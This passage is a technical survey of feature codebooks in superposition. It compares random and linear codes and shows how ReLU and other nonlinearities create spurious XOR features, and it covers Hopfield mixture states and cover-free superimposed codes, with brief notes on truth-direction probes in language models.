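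Vompa's result doesn't cover linear codes, but a similar one follows from Bernstein's inequality, which uses both the variance and the largest possible value of a sum. The k overlaps that disturb a readout have the same total variance in a random linear codebook as in a random one, since their signs at each position are pairwise independent, but all k signs can agree more often in a linear codebook. With the threshold at one half, the required number of dimensions rises from 8k ln(2M/δ) to (28/3)k ln(2M/δ), an increase of one sixth.

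The table applies these bounds to 2²⁰ features with a 1% chance of failure.

| Requirement | Random codebook | Random linear codebook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions to read every mixture of ten features | about 23,300 | about 13,800 |
| Dimensions to read one given mixture of ten features | about 1,530 | about 1,790 |
| Active features in 1,000 dimensions, every mixture | 2 | 3 |
| Active features in 1,000 dimensions, one given mixture | 6 | 5 |

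When codewords are added as real numbers, closure therefore makes little difference to an inner-product readout. It matters far more whether the guarantee covers every mixture or only a given one.

A threshold of one half also requires more dimensions than necessary, because many more features are absent than active and each absent one could cause a false alarm. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions are needed when the active set is random and the codebook has random, normally distributed entries. By its formula, the best threshold for ten active features out of 2²⁰ is about 0.71. To first order, using this threshold instead of one half lowers the required number of dimensions from about 1,100 to about 550.

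Li and colleagues' main example is a layer that outputs, for every pair of features, whether both are active. With the best threshold, all outputs are correct with high probability once n exceeds about 2k ln M, if ln k is small compared with ln M. For the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, n has to be twice as large. The requirements differ because errors cluster. A feature with unusually strong interference can make the outputs wrong for many of the pairs that contain it, so a rare bad draw adds many errors to the average.

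### Low average overlap can hide identical codewords

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) show in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* why judging a codebook by its average squared overlap, as some researchers do, can mislead. With readouts scaled to give 1 for their own feature, the average squared interference between features is at least (M−n)/(n(M−1)). In their measurements, random codebooks came within 0.05% of this minimum. A full linear code, including its all-zero word, reaches it exactly if no two columns of its generator matrix are equal, because the rows of the matrix whose columns are the ±1 codewords are then perpendicular.

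Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 published codebooks from trained language models, most of them from sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose activations into feature directions. All 40 were further from the minimum than random codebooks of the same shape, by 0.5% to 20%. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the language model has learned.

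A codebook can reach the minimum exactly and still be useless. Borobia and colleagues give the example of one that repeats the same set of perpendicular vectors several times, so some features have identical codewords. Comparing codewords in pairs easily reveals such duplicates, but larger mixtures can coincide even when every pair has a low overlap.

### Two mixtures with the same sum

Sixteen dimensions are enough to show this. We label the positions with the four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111. The codebook has 32 codewords, one for each feature. Sixteen are spikes, with a 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere, and the other 16 are Walsh vectors, also labeled with four-bit strings. The Walsh vector with label a has the entry ¼ at position x if a and x both have a 1 in an even number of places, and −¼ otherwise. Multiplied by 4, the Walsh vectors are the ±1 codewords of a linear code.

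All spikes are perpendicular to one another, as are all Walsh vectors, and the overlap of a spike with a Walsh vector is ¼ or −¼. The four positions 0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011 are closed under XOR. Four Walsh vectors have the same sign at all four of these positions:

| Walsh vector | 0000 to 0011 | 0100 to 0111 | 1000 to 1011 | 1100 to 1111 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | + + + + | + + + + | + + + + | + + + + |
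| 0100 | + + + + | − − − − | + + + + | − − − − |
| 1000 | + + + + | + + + + | − − − − | − − − − |
| 1100 | + + + + | − − − − | − − − − | + + + + |

Each entry is ¼ or −¼, and the four vectors add up to 1 at the first four positions and 0 at the other twelve. The four spikes at the first four positions have the same sum, so two mixtures of four features, with no feature in common, produce the same activation vector. The inner-product readouts are 1 for all eight of these features and 0 for the other 24. Because the two mixtures give the same vector, even a nonlinear readout cannot distinguish them.

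In this codebook μ is ¼, so the threshold condition guarantees uniqueness only for mixtures of up to two active features. Mixtures of three are also unique, but proving this takes another argument. Suppose that a nonzero vector of length L can be written both as a weighted sum of p spikes and as a weighted sum of q Walsh vectors. The squares of the q weights add up to L², so no entry is larger than L√q/4. Only p entries are nonzero, so L² ≤ pqL²/16. Hence pq is at least 16 and p + q is at least 8. *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases* (Elad and Bruckstein, 2002) proves a result of this kind for any two orthonormal bases.

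The *spark* of a codebook is the smallest number of codewords that are linearly dependent, and here it is 8. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) introduced the idea. *Full Spark Frames* (Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon, 2011) explains that a mixture of fewer than spark/2 features can't equal any other mixture of the same number of features or fewer, whatever their strengths. The argument is similar to the one for minimum distance and XOR. If two different mixtures were equal, their codewords together would contain a linearly dependent set, which can't be smaller than the spark. With spark/2 or more active features, some mixtures have more than one explanation.

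Generic random vectors avoid the coincidence. In n dimensions, any n + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most n + 1. A codebook whose entries are drawn independently from continuous distributions reaches this maximum with probability one. With 32 such vectors in 16 dimensions, the spark is 17, and mixtures of up to eight features are unique at any strengths. If all strengths are exactly 1, each of the 2³² sets of features has its own sum, because any two different sets have equal sums with probability zero and there are only finitely many pairs of sets.

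Distinct sums can still be too close together to tell apart in noisy activations, and the spark doesn't measure how far apart they are. Alexeev and colleagues also show that checking whether a codebook has the largest possible spark is computationally hard. Structure doesn't necessarily make the spark small, though, since codewords of the form (1, α, α², …, αⁿ⁻¹), with a different number α for each feature, always reach the maximum.

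### Coincidences in large linear codebooks

The spike-and-Walsh codebook isn't itself a linear code, but large linear codebooks have a similar weakness. According to *Restricted Isometry of Fourier Matrices and List Decodability of Random Linear Codes* (Cheraghchi, Guruswami and Velingker, 2012), the ±1 codewords of a random linear code form a matrix made of random rows of the full table of Walsh vectors. *An Improved Lower Bound for Sparse Reconstruction from Subsampled Hadamard Matrices* (Błasiok, Lopatto and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a wide range of k, the number of rows in such a matrix must be at least proportional to k log k log(M/k) for every mixture of k features to be unique. Codewords with normally distributed entries need only a number of dimensions proportional to k log(M/k), so linear structure adds a factor of about log k to the dimensions needed for unique mixtures.

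The proof uses the same relation between XOR-closed sets as the 16-dimensional example. If a linear codebook has too few dimensions for its size, it almost certainly contains k codewords that are closed under XOR and whose real sum is zero at every position. If the corresponding features were all active at equal strength, the activation vector would be the same as if no features were active.

We can use the same approach to find how likely two sets of features are to have equal sums in a codebook of 2²⁰ random linear codewords in 1,000 dimensions. Each codeword has a 20-bit label showing which of the 20 basis words are XORed to produce it. Suppose we take 16 labels that are closed under XOR, and XOR them with two different strings to get two separate sets of 16 labels. At any position, the 16 codewords in each set either have eight plus signs and eight minus signs, which cancel, or all have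 the same sign. The two sums differ only at positions where all signs agree within each set but are opposite between the sets. This happens at any one position with probability 1/32, so the probability that the sums are equal at all 1,000 positions is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

That probability is small, but there are about 4 × 10²⁴ ways to choose a closed set of 16 labels and a distinct displacement between its two copies. We therefore expect about 6 × 10¹⁰ of these choices to give equal sums, and a variance calculation shows that at least one does with probability above 99.9%. For independently drawn ±1 codewords of the same length and number, the expected number of pairs of separate 16-member sets with equal sums is below 2⁻²²⁰⁰.

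Such a coincidence is still very unlikely to affect a randomly chosen mixture. A codebook of this size has about 10⁸³ sets of 16 features, and the expected share that coincide with another set is less than one in 10⁶⁰. Calderbank and colleagues proved a general result that agrees with this estimate for codebooks closed under entrywise multiplication, which for ±1 entries is closure under XOR. Their result also requires that the matrix of codewords have perpendicular rows that each sum to zero, and that the entries of every codeword except the all-ones word nearly cancel.

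If the entries cancel well enough and n is large enough compared with k log M, all but an exponentially small fraction of mixtures of k features have a unique representation and almost the same length as if the codewords were perpendicular. Closure makes the proof easier, for the same reason that it improves Raviv's bound. Calderbank and colleagues prove uniqueness separately, because two mixtures can coincide even if almost all mixtures have nearly the right length.

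The result assumes that all sets of k features are equally likely to be active. In real inputs, related features occur together, and a network might give them related codewords. If the labels of features that often occur together formed a set closed under XOR, or a shifted copy of one, the rare coincidences could become common. An independently drawn codebook doesn't have this problem, because its codewords have no systematic relation to which features occur together.

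## How nonlinear neurons bring back the ambiguity of linear codes

An inner-product readout of a real sum works about equally well with linear and random codebooks. In most networks, however, the sum passes through neurons before the readout in a later layer, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input. If the codewords have ±1 entries and each neuron receives one entry of the sum, this step multiplies codewords entry by entry, which is the same as XORing their bits.

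### A ReLU applied to the sum of two codewords

At each neuron, the entries of a and b are both +1, both −1 or opposite, so they add up to 2, −2 or 0. A ReLU turns these sums into 2, 0 and 0. The following formula gives the same values:

ReLU(a + b) = (1 + a + b + ab)/2.

Here ab is the entrywise product and 1 is the vector of ones. If both entries are +1, the four terms sum to 4, and half of that is 2. In the other cases, two terms are +1 and two are −1, which gives 0. Since ab is the ±1 form of a ⊕ b, the output for a linear code contains the codeword of a third feature, at the same strength as the codewords of the two active features.

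In the simplex code, A + B is (2, 0, 0, 0, 0, −2, −2), and the ReLU leaves only the 2 at the first position. A, B and C have +1 at that position and the other four features have −1, so the readouts for A, B and the absent C are all 2, while those for D, E, F and G are −2. Before the ReLU, treating every feature with a positive readout as active gave the right answer for all 128 sets of features. After the ReLU, the same method gives C as active too when only A and B are.

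A better readout can't solve this, because the output no longer shows which two features were active. The expression 1 + a + b + ab stays the same if we swap any of a, b and ab, so any two of these three features produce the same output. All three together produce that output at 1.5 times the length. The 21 pairs in the simplex code therefore give only seven different outputs. This is the same ambiguity as with OR, since the ReLU output is 2 exactly where the OR of the two codewords' bits is 0. Transformers, the networks behind language models, add each layer's output to its input, so the original sum remains available alongside the ambiguous output.

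Unequal strengths help only partly. If a has strength x₁ and b has a smaller positive strength x₂, the output is

ReLU(x₁a + x₂b) = (x₁ + x₁a + x₂b + x₂ab)/2.

The spurious feature a ⊕ b then has the same strength as b, the weaker active feature. The stronger feature, a, can be told apart from both, but b and a ⊕ b remain indistinguishable.

The product ab also appears with a random codebook, but there it is just another random vector, and its overlap with any codeword is typically about 1/√n. With 1,000 neurons, the two active features score about 500 after the ReLU, and absent ones typically score within about 32 of zero. A random linear codebook gives the same scores, except that the absent feature with codeword a ⊕ b also scores about 500. If every nonzero codeword represents a feature, each active pair produces one such error.

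### Other activation functions and larger mixtures

The ReLU is one of many activation functions, as the functions that neurons apply are known. For any activation function f, the output for two active features is a weighted sum of 1, a, b and ab, because a + b takes only three values. Solving for the weights gives (f(2) − f(−2))/4 for a and b, and for the product

(f(2) − 2f(0) + f(−2))/4.

This coefficient measures how far f departs from a straight line between −2 and 2.

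| Activation function | Coefficient of a and b | Coefficient of a ⊕ b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU after subtracting 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ReLU after adding 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Square | 0 | 2 |
| tanh | 0.48 | 0 |

The strength of the spurious feature depends on the neuron's bias, the constant added to its input. When the bias is between −2 and 0, the spurious feature is exactly as strong as the active ones. A positive bias weakens it, and at +2 or above it disappears, because every input then falls on the straight part of the ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with squaring removes both active features and leaves only their product, which is the spurious feature.

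With more active features, the ReLU produces more spurious features, but each is weaker. The reason is that ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. The first part passes on the sum at half strength. The second part is the same for x and −x, so it can contribute only a constant and products of an even number of codewords. For three active features, the result is

ReLU(a + b + d) = 3/4 + (a + b + d)/2 + (ab + ad + bd)/4.

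The same calculation works for any number of active features. The table assumes that no two pairs of them have the same XOR.

| Active features | XORs of two active features | Strength relative to an active feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 3/8 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.27 |

Products of four, six or more codewords also appear, but none has a larger coefficient than the products of two. Pairs are therefore the hardest to exclude with a threshold. Ten active features produce 45 pairs, each of which appears as a weak spurious feature.

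Activation functions with f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh, have no pair term. For these odd functions, the first spurious term appears with three active features. It is the product abd, with the coefficient (f(3) − 3f(1))/4. Cubing each entry gives

(a + b + d)³ = 7(a + b + d) + 6abd,

so the absent feature a ⊕ b ⊕ d appears at six sevenths of the strength of the active ones. In the simplex code with A, B and D active, the active features then score 29 and the absent G scores 21, whereas the other absent features score −27.

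Replacing each entry of the sum by its sign, which amounts to a majority vote of the three codewords, gives

sign(a + b + d) = (a + b + d − abd)/2.

Here the product has a minus sign, so the score of G drops to −5, while the active features score 3 and the other absent features score −1. The same happens with tanh and any other odd function that flattens out for large inputs. Closure then makes G easier to reject, unless the codebook also contains the inverted codeword −abd.

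XORing every codeword with a fixed offset z, the repair used in the modulo-2 case, removes only some of these terms. It keeps products of an even number of codewords out of the codebook. ReLU neurons without a bias produce no other products, so the offset removes every spurious codeword they create. In the inverted simplex code, for example, two active features each score 4 after the ReLU, the feature of their XOR scores −4, and the other four score 0. Each of the 21 pairs of these seven features gives a different output.

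A product of three codewords still represents a feature, so the offset doesn't help with cubing, and it doesn't fully protect ReLU neurons with a bias either. With a bias of −1, three active features produce an output only where all three codewords are +1, and this output contains the product of the three codewords as strongly as it contains each codeword. Independently drawn codewords avoid both kinds of coincidence.

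### Mixture states in associative memory

The majority formula also describes a well-known fault in Hopfield networks, a classic model of associative memory. A Hopfield network has N neurons with values ±1 and stores patterns of N such values. Each neuron repeatedly takes the sign of a weighted sum of the others, which is meant to return a damaged pattern to its stored form. Under Hebb's rule, the weight between two neurons is proportional to the sum, over all stored patterns, of the product of their values.

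With these weights, the input to a neuron is the sum of the stored patterns' values at that neuron, each multiplied by the pattern's overlap with the current state. Suppose the current state is the majority vote of three random stored patterns a, b and d. By the formula above, it has an overlap of about 1/2 with each of them. The inputs are therefore about (a + b + d)/2, and their signs reproduce the majority vote, so the network stays in this state even though nobody stored it.

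Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) analysed such states with methods from statistical physics in *Spin-glass models of neural networks*. In their model, a temperature sets how random the neurons' updates are. They found that mixtures of stored patterns become stable below about 46% of the temperature at which the network starts to retrieve patterns. Mixtures of two patterns, however, are unstable. *Multitasking network with fast noise* (2013) explains that two random patterns cancel at half of the neurons, so the sign of their sum is undefined there.

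Gayrard (2025), in *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks*, proved that mixtures of any fixed odd number of random patterns are stable in large networks, provided the network doesn't store too many patterns. In the classical network, the maximum number of patterns grows in proportion to N/ln N, where N is the number of neurons, as it does for the stability of the patterns themselves. The result also covers newer networks that replace the classical quadratic energy with higher powers or an exponential, and can store far more patterns. The number of mixtures of three grows with the cube of the number of patterns. A network with 100 patterns has 161,700 of them, not counting those that include inverted patterns.

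Gayrard's patterns are random, so this fault doesn't require closure. A random codebook keeps a mixture from passing for a fourth stored pattern, but a network with feedback can still settle into the mixture. Closure does make the mixture more attractive, as the network's energy shows. Each update lowers the energy or leaves it unchanged, so stable states are its local minima. In the classical model, the energy is minus half the sum of the squared overlaps between the state and the stored patterns. A stored pattern has an overlap of 1 with itself and about 0 with the others, so its energy is about −1/2. The majority vote of three patterns has an overlap of 1/2 with each of them, which gives it a higher energy of about −3/8.

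If the network also stores abd, as closure under XOR requires, the majority vote has a fourth overlap of −1/2. Its energy falls to −1/2, which makes it as deep a minimum as a stored pattern. The inputs to the neurons become (a + b + d − abd)/2, which is +1 or −1 everywhere, whereas without abd the weakest inputs were ±1/2.

The fault depends strongly on having neurons with only two states. Roudi and Treves (2003), in *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories*, studied networks of threshold-linear neurons, which behave like ReLUs with an adjustable slope and threshold. They found that mixtures of two or three patterns could be stable when the patterns were binary, but only in a limited range of settings. They found no stable mixtures when the patterns had three activity levels or exponentially distributed levels. Simulations in *Statistical mechanics of vector Hopfield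 network near and above saturation* (2025), where each neuron's state is a vector, also showed no stable mixtures of three patterns. The network moved towards the mixture at first but always ended in one of the three patterns.

### Storing a complete linear code

Hebb's rule fails completely when a Hopfield network stores every codeword of a linear code. For a code with k basis words, the weight between neurons i and j is the sum, over all 2ᵏ codewords, of the product of entries i and j. If columns i and j of the generator matrix differ, at least one basis word has different bits at these two positions. XORing each codeword with that basis word puts the codewords in pairs, and the product of entries i and j has opposite signs within each pair, so the weight is zero.

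For i = j, every product is 1 and the total is 2ᵏ. If all columns are distinct, the weight matrix is therefore 2ᵏ times the identity matrix. All 2ⁿ states then have the same energy, so codewords are no more stable than any other state. Hopfield networks normally omit the connection from a neuron to itself, which here leaves every weight at zero. Leaving out the all-zero word, as in the simplex codebook of seven features, lowers every weight by 1. The energy is then lowest for strings with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. In the simplex example, 70 of the 128 strings share the lowest energy, and only seven of them represent features.

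Other learning rules have a similar limitation. Suppose an energy contains only constants, single neurons and products of two neurons, and that the generator matrix has distinct, nonzero columns. Single entries and products of two entries then average to zero over the codewords, as they do over all strings, so the average energy is the same for both. If every codeword had the lowest possible energy, every other string would too. Pairwise connections among these n neurons therefore cannot make the codewords the only lowest-energy states.

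Products of more than two neurons can. Chaudhuri and Fiete (2017), in *Associative content-addressable networks with exponentially many robust stable states*, turn each parity check into the product of the ±1 values at the positions it selects. The product is +1 if the check passes and −1 if it fails. For the four checks given earlier for the simplex code, this method gives the energy

E = −s₁s₂s₃ − s₁s₄s₅ − s₁s₆s₇ − s₂s₄s₆.

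The energy has a minimum of −4, which only the eight codewords reach, and each failed check adds 2. A network with extra hidden neurons can produce an equivalent energy using only pairwise connections.

A network can have the right minima and still fail to find the nearest one. Chaudhuri and Fiete consider Hamming codes, which can in principle correct any single wrong bit. After one error, flipping the wrong bit back satisfies every check, but about half of the other possible flips also lower the energy or leave it unchanged. A network that accepts any such flip can easily move away from the correct codeword. Chaudhuri and Fiete argue that this kind of local correction needs codes in which each bit takes part in few checks and small groups of bits share few checks.

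### Codewords and neurons have to line up

The ReLU identity requires the two-valued entries of the codewords to arrive at separate neurons. Whether this happens depends on each feature's input weights to the neurons, not on its vector in an earlier layer. If a weight matrix rotates the codewords generically before the ReLU, each neuron receives a mixture of many entries instead of just one.

In that case, the contributions of a, b and a ⊕ b to a neuron's input are nearly uncorrelated and approximately normally distributed, so they behave like independent variables, even though a and b determine a ⊕ b at every position of the original codewords. For normally distributed inputs, Stein's lemma implies that the ReLU halves every inner-product score on average. With 1,000 neurons and readouts that use the rotated codewords, a and b score about 500 each. The absent feature a ⊕ b now scores like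 the other absent features, typically within about 32 of zero. A rotation leaves all overlaps unchanged, so measuring overlaps alone can't show whether a network has this problem.

Training can give each neuron input weights that take only two values, though these weights don't necessarily form a linear code. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of ReLU neurons followed by a linear readout to report, for every pair of on-off inputs, whether both were on. The standard set-up had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. After training, each neuron's two weight values were typically about 0.1 and −0.25, and about three quarters of its weights were positive. Newgas found no discernible pattern in which input got which value.

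Each input therefore had a two-valued codeword over the neurons, and the codebook looked random. With the typical weights and a bias of 0.05, a neuron responds to two active inputs only if its weights for both are positive. The product term is then as strong as the terms for the two inputs, as in the ReLU identity. But if the codewords are as random as they look, the product almost certainly does not resemble the codeword of a third input.

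When about ten or more inputs were on at once, the network increasingly replaced this solution with cruder ones, such as outputting roughly 0.4 times the number of inputs in the pair that were on.

### When the product of two codewords is useful

Newgas's network depends on the product term to detect when two inputs are both on (the logical AND). For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, according to whether each input's weight is high or low. The readout adds the outputs of the groups where both weights are high or both are low, and subtracts the outputs of the other two. Apart from scaling for the sizes of the groups, this is an inner product of the outputs with the product of the two codewords.

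The ReLU identity explains why this works. If only a is active, the output is (1 + a)/2, which has almost no overlap with ab in a typical codebook. If both features are active, the product appears in the output and the readout responds. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for a layer with random, normally distributed weights and no bias. The readout weights are positive at neurons where the two inputs' weights have the same sign and negative elsewhere. For a fixed number of active inputs, the error shrinks roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of neurons. The AND of every pair can therefore be read from a layer that wasn't trained to compute it.

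A linear codebook loses this ability because the readout for "A and B" is the same vector as the readout for C. In the simplex code, seven features and 21 pairs would have to share seven readout vectors. The conflict disappears only if C means "A and B", in which case the ReLU computes the feature and closure assigns it the right codeword.

Features that take the values +1 and −1, instead of on and off, turn the product into an XOR of the features themselves. If p and q are such values, then

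ReLU(pa + qb) = (1 + pa + qb + pq·ab)/2.

The coefficient pq is +1 if the two features agree and −1 if they differ. A single layer of ReLU neurons therefore produces separate directions for both features and for their XOR.

Language models contain at least one useful direction of this kind. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, collected activations for true and false statements, some of them negated with "not". They approximated each activation vector as

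μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, and p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and the sign of t_P's contribution depends on both truth and negation. The product τp has a natural meaning, since it shows whether the statement would be true without the "not". Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families.

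Bürger and colleagues fitted these directions to activations and did not trace how the models compute them, so the ReLU identity is only one possible explanation. Whatever its origin, the XOR direction causes problems for classifiers trained only on affirmative statements. Such a classifier can't distinguish τ from τp, because p is always +1 in its training data. It learns a combination of t_G and t_P, and the two parts work against each other on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues found that it fails to separate true from false negated statements, whereas t_G alone works well for both affirmative and negated statements.

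Marks raised a more general version of this problem in 2024, after observing that linear readouts can often recover the XOR of two features from a language model's activations. Marks argued that this should make classifiers unreliable whenever some other feature never varies in their training data. Newgas replies that an XOR readout needs larger weights than a readout of a single feature. In the worked example, the combined weights on the four groups of neurons are about 2.4 times as large for the XOR as for a single input. Training methods that penalise large weights will therefore tend to favour the single feature, which may explain why many classifiers still work on new kinds of data.

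## Codes built so that sums of codewords stay apart

Offsets and BCH columns keep mixtures recognisable when codewords add by XOR, but neurons often preserve different information about the codewords. After a ReLU, the sum of two ±1 codewords is positive only where both bits are 0, so it shows only the OR of their bits. If codewords have entries 0 and 1, neurons compute the OR directly when they saturate at the level produced by one active input. Coding theorists have designed codebooks for OR since the 1960s, and later designed them for real sums too. They call both kinds superimposed codes.

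### No OR of a few codewords may contain another

Kautz and Singleton (1964), in *Nonrandom Binary Superimposed Codes*, wanted to improve a filing system that kept one card per document, with notches along an edge. Each keyword had a codeword that specified notch positions, and each card carried the OR of its keywords' codewords. To find the documents with a given keyword, a user pushed bars up under the stack at that keyword's positions. Cards with notches at all of them stayed down and the rest rose. Sometimes an irrelevant card stayed down too, because its keywords together had notches at all those positions. This "false drop" is the same kind of error as a spurious feature.

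The codes in use were random, typically with three or four notches per keyword. Kautz and Singleton objected that any particular random code can contain bad combinations. The usual error estimates also assumed that keywords are equally common and independent, which is unrealistic for both documents and network features.

A codebook is *s-cover-free* if no OR of s codewords contains all the 1s of another codeword. This guarantees that when at most s features are active, a readout that checks whether all of a feature's positions are on never reports an inactive feature as active.

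Kautz and Singleton ruled out ordinary linear codes, which usually include a codeword with so many 1s that it contains other codewords. A linear code also includes the XOR of any two of its codewords, a and b. This XOR has 1s only where a or b has one, so the OR of a and b always contains it. Every complete linear code with at least two basis words therefore fails as soon as two features are active.

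A subset of a linear code's codewords can still serve as a codebook. Suppose every codeword has w 1s and any two have at most λ of them in common. Then s codewords together contain at most sλ of another codeword's 1s, so the codebook is s-cover-free if sλ is less than w. In a Hamming code, any two codewords with three 1s have at most one 1 in common, so no two of them together contain all the 1s of a third. These codewords provide n(n−1)/6 features in n dimensions, or 155 features in 31 dimensions. For n = 7, they are the inverted codewords of A to G in the simplex example, so the offset that separated pairs from single features under XOR also separates them under OR.

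### 343 features in 49 dimensions

Larger codebooks can be built from polynomials. There are 7³ = 343 polynomials c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² whose coefficients are whole numbers from 0 to 6, one for each feature. Evaluating a polynomial at x = 0, 1, …, 6, with all arithmetic modulo 7, gives seven values, which form a codeword of a Reed–Solomon code. One-hot coding then turns each value into a block of seven bits with a single 1 in the position for that value, so 0 becomes 1000000 and 6 becomes 0000001. The final codeword has 49 bits, seven of which are 1.

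Two different polynomials of degree below 3 agree at two points at most, because their difference has at most two zeros. Any two codewords therefore share at most two 1s. Three codewords together cover at most six of the seven 1s in a fourth, so the codebook is 3-cover-free.

The strings of seven values form a linear code, since the sum of two polynomials of degree below 3 is another one. For example:

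| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values of x² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Values of x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Values of x² + x | 0 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Closure under addition does no harm here because one-hot coding doesn't preserve addition. At x = 2, the polynomials x² and x have the values 4 and 2, which are coded as 0000100 and 0010000. The OR of these is 0010100, but the sum of the values, 6, is coded as 0000001. Across all seven positions, the OR of the codewords for x² and x contains only one of the seven 1s in the codeword for x² + x, the one at x = 0. For any two nonzero polynomials p and q, the sum p + q equals p only where q is zero and equals q only where p is zero, so the OR of their codewords contains at most four of the 1s in the codeword for p + q.

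A random codebook of the same shape would be much less reliable. If each feature had a randomly drawn value in each block, three active features would contain all the 1s of a given absent feature with probability (127/343)⁷, or about one in 1,050. With 340 absent features, each mixture of three would produce about 0.32 spurious features on average, compared with none for the polynomial codebook.

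Readouts also work on the real sum of these codewords. With up to three features active at strength 1, an active feature scores at least 7 and an absent one at most 6. A ReLU without a bias leaves the sum unchanged, because 0/1 codewords with positive strengths never add up to a negative number. It therefore doesn't create the spurious products that ReLUs create from ±1 codewords.

When codewords are combined with OR, the number of active positions distinguishes one feature from two or more. A single feature switches on 7 of the 49 positions, two features switch on 12 to 14, and three or more switch on at least 15. A readout can use this to respond only when a particular feature is active alone. It adds the activity at that feature's seven positions and subtracts the activity everywhere else. The score is 7 if the feature is alone, at most 2 if any others are also active, and at most 0 if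 the feature is absent. A threshold of 4 therefore rejects every mixture, however many features it contains.

In a real sum, total activity depends on strength, so two features at half strength look the same as one at full strength. Counting nonzero positions avoids this confusion. *Signature codes for weighted binary adder channel and multimedia fingerprinting* (2019) uses the same property for sums with unknown positive strengths. If one set contains a feature that another lacks, a cover-free codebook has a position where that feature has a 1 and every member of the other set has a 0. The first set's sum is positive there and the other's is zero, whatever the strengths. Noise can still hide the difference if the feature is very weak.

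### How many active features a codebook for OR can allow

In 49 dimensions, using polynomials of higher degree gives more features but allows fewer to be active at once. Adding seven codewords, each filling one whole block with 1s, to those from polynomials of degree below 2 does not weaken the guarantee.

| Polynomials | Features | Most 1s that two codewords share | Active features allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
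| Degree below 2, plus whole blocks | 56 | 1 | 6 |
| Degree below 3 | 343 | 2 | 3 |
| Degree below 4 | 2,401 | 3 | 2 |
| Degree below 7 | 823,543 | 6 | 1 |

*A proof of the strong Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Hu and Zhang, 2026) confirms a conjecture from 1985 that an s-cover-free codebook with more codewords than dimensions needs at least (s + 1)² dimensions. A codebook in superposition can therefore guarantee correct detection for at most six active features in 49 dimensions, and at most 30 with 1,000 neurons that each compute an OR. *The asymptotic Erdős–Frankl–Füredi cover-free conjecture* (Huang and Liu, 2026) had just proved a slightly weaker bound of s² + s + 2 dimensions.

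Hu and Zhang's proof starts from the fact that if there are more codewords than dimensions, some positively weighted sum of codewords equals a positively weighted sum of other codewords. The two groups must then have 1s at the same positions, so the OR of each group contains every codeword in the other. Because the codebook is s-cover-free, it takes the OR of at least s + 1 other codewords to contain any one codeword, so each group has at least s + 1 members.

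Let P be the group with the larger total weight and N the other group. Let pₓ be the probability that a member of N, drawn with probability proportional to its weight, has a 1 at position x. Hu and Zhang show that, for every codeword in P, the sum of 1/pₓ over the positions of its 1s is at least (s + 1)². The weighted average of these sums over P is at most n, so n is at least (s + 1)².

When a codebook has many more features than dimensions, the required length also depends on M, the number of features. *Ultra-Resilient Superimposed Codes* (De Marco and Kowalski, 2025) summarises the known bounds. A length proportional to s² log(M/s) is enough, and every codebook needs at least about s² log M / log s. Reading out every mixture with inner products requires nearly the same length when codewords are added as real vectors.

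Reed–Solomon codes need somewhat more, about s² log² M / log²(s log M) dimensions. Ngo and Rudra (2011), in *(Strongly) Explicit Constructions*, describe how Porat and Rothschild reduced this to s² log M. They kept the one-hot step but replaced the polynomials with a linear code over an alphabet of roughly 2s to 4s symbols. Their algorithm chooses the entries of the code's generator matrix one at a time, picking the value that minimises the expected number of codewords with too few nonzero symbols. This is practical because the difference between two codewords is itself a codeword, so the algorithm can examine individual codewords instead of all pairs.

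A designer can't gain much by considering more than the overlap between pairs of codewords. If every two codewords share less than 1/s of their 1s, the codebook is s-cover-free. Füredi and Ruszinkó (1997), in *Superimposed Codes are Almost Big Distance Ones*, proved an approximate converse, that for long codewords no s-cover-free codebook has a higher rate than the best codebook in which every two codewords share less than (log log s)/s of their 1s. For small s, the known lower and upper bounds are still far apart. The rates in *Bounds on the rate of superimposed codes* (2014) correspond to between 2^(0.18n) and 2^(0.32n) features for s = 2, and between 2^(0.03n) and 2^(0.08n) for s = 6.

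### Listing pairs, and dealing with damage

A layer that has to list pairs of active features needs fewer dimensions if it can use a more complicated readout. Kautz and Singleton start with the columns of a parity-check matrix whose pairwise XORs are all distinct, and replace each 0 with 01 and each 1 with 10. Where two codewords have the same bit, their OR is again 01 or 10, and where they differ, it is 11. The OR therefore determines the XOR, and any 11 shows that more than one feature is active. With BCH columns, this gives 1,048,575 features in 80 dimensions. The polynomial construction needs 121 dimensions to handle two active features out of at least as many, but it allows a simpler readout.

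A network can do something similar by giving each entry x of the sum two ReLU neurons with opposite signs. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the two outputs preserve the whole real sum. This removes the ambiguity that a single ReLU per entry creates in a linear codebook, but it requires twice as many neurons.

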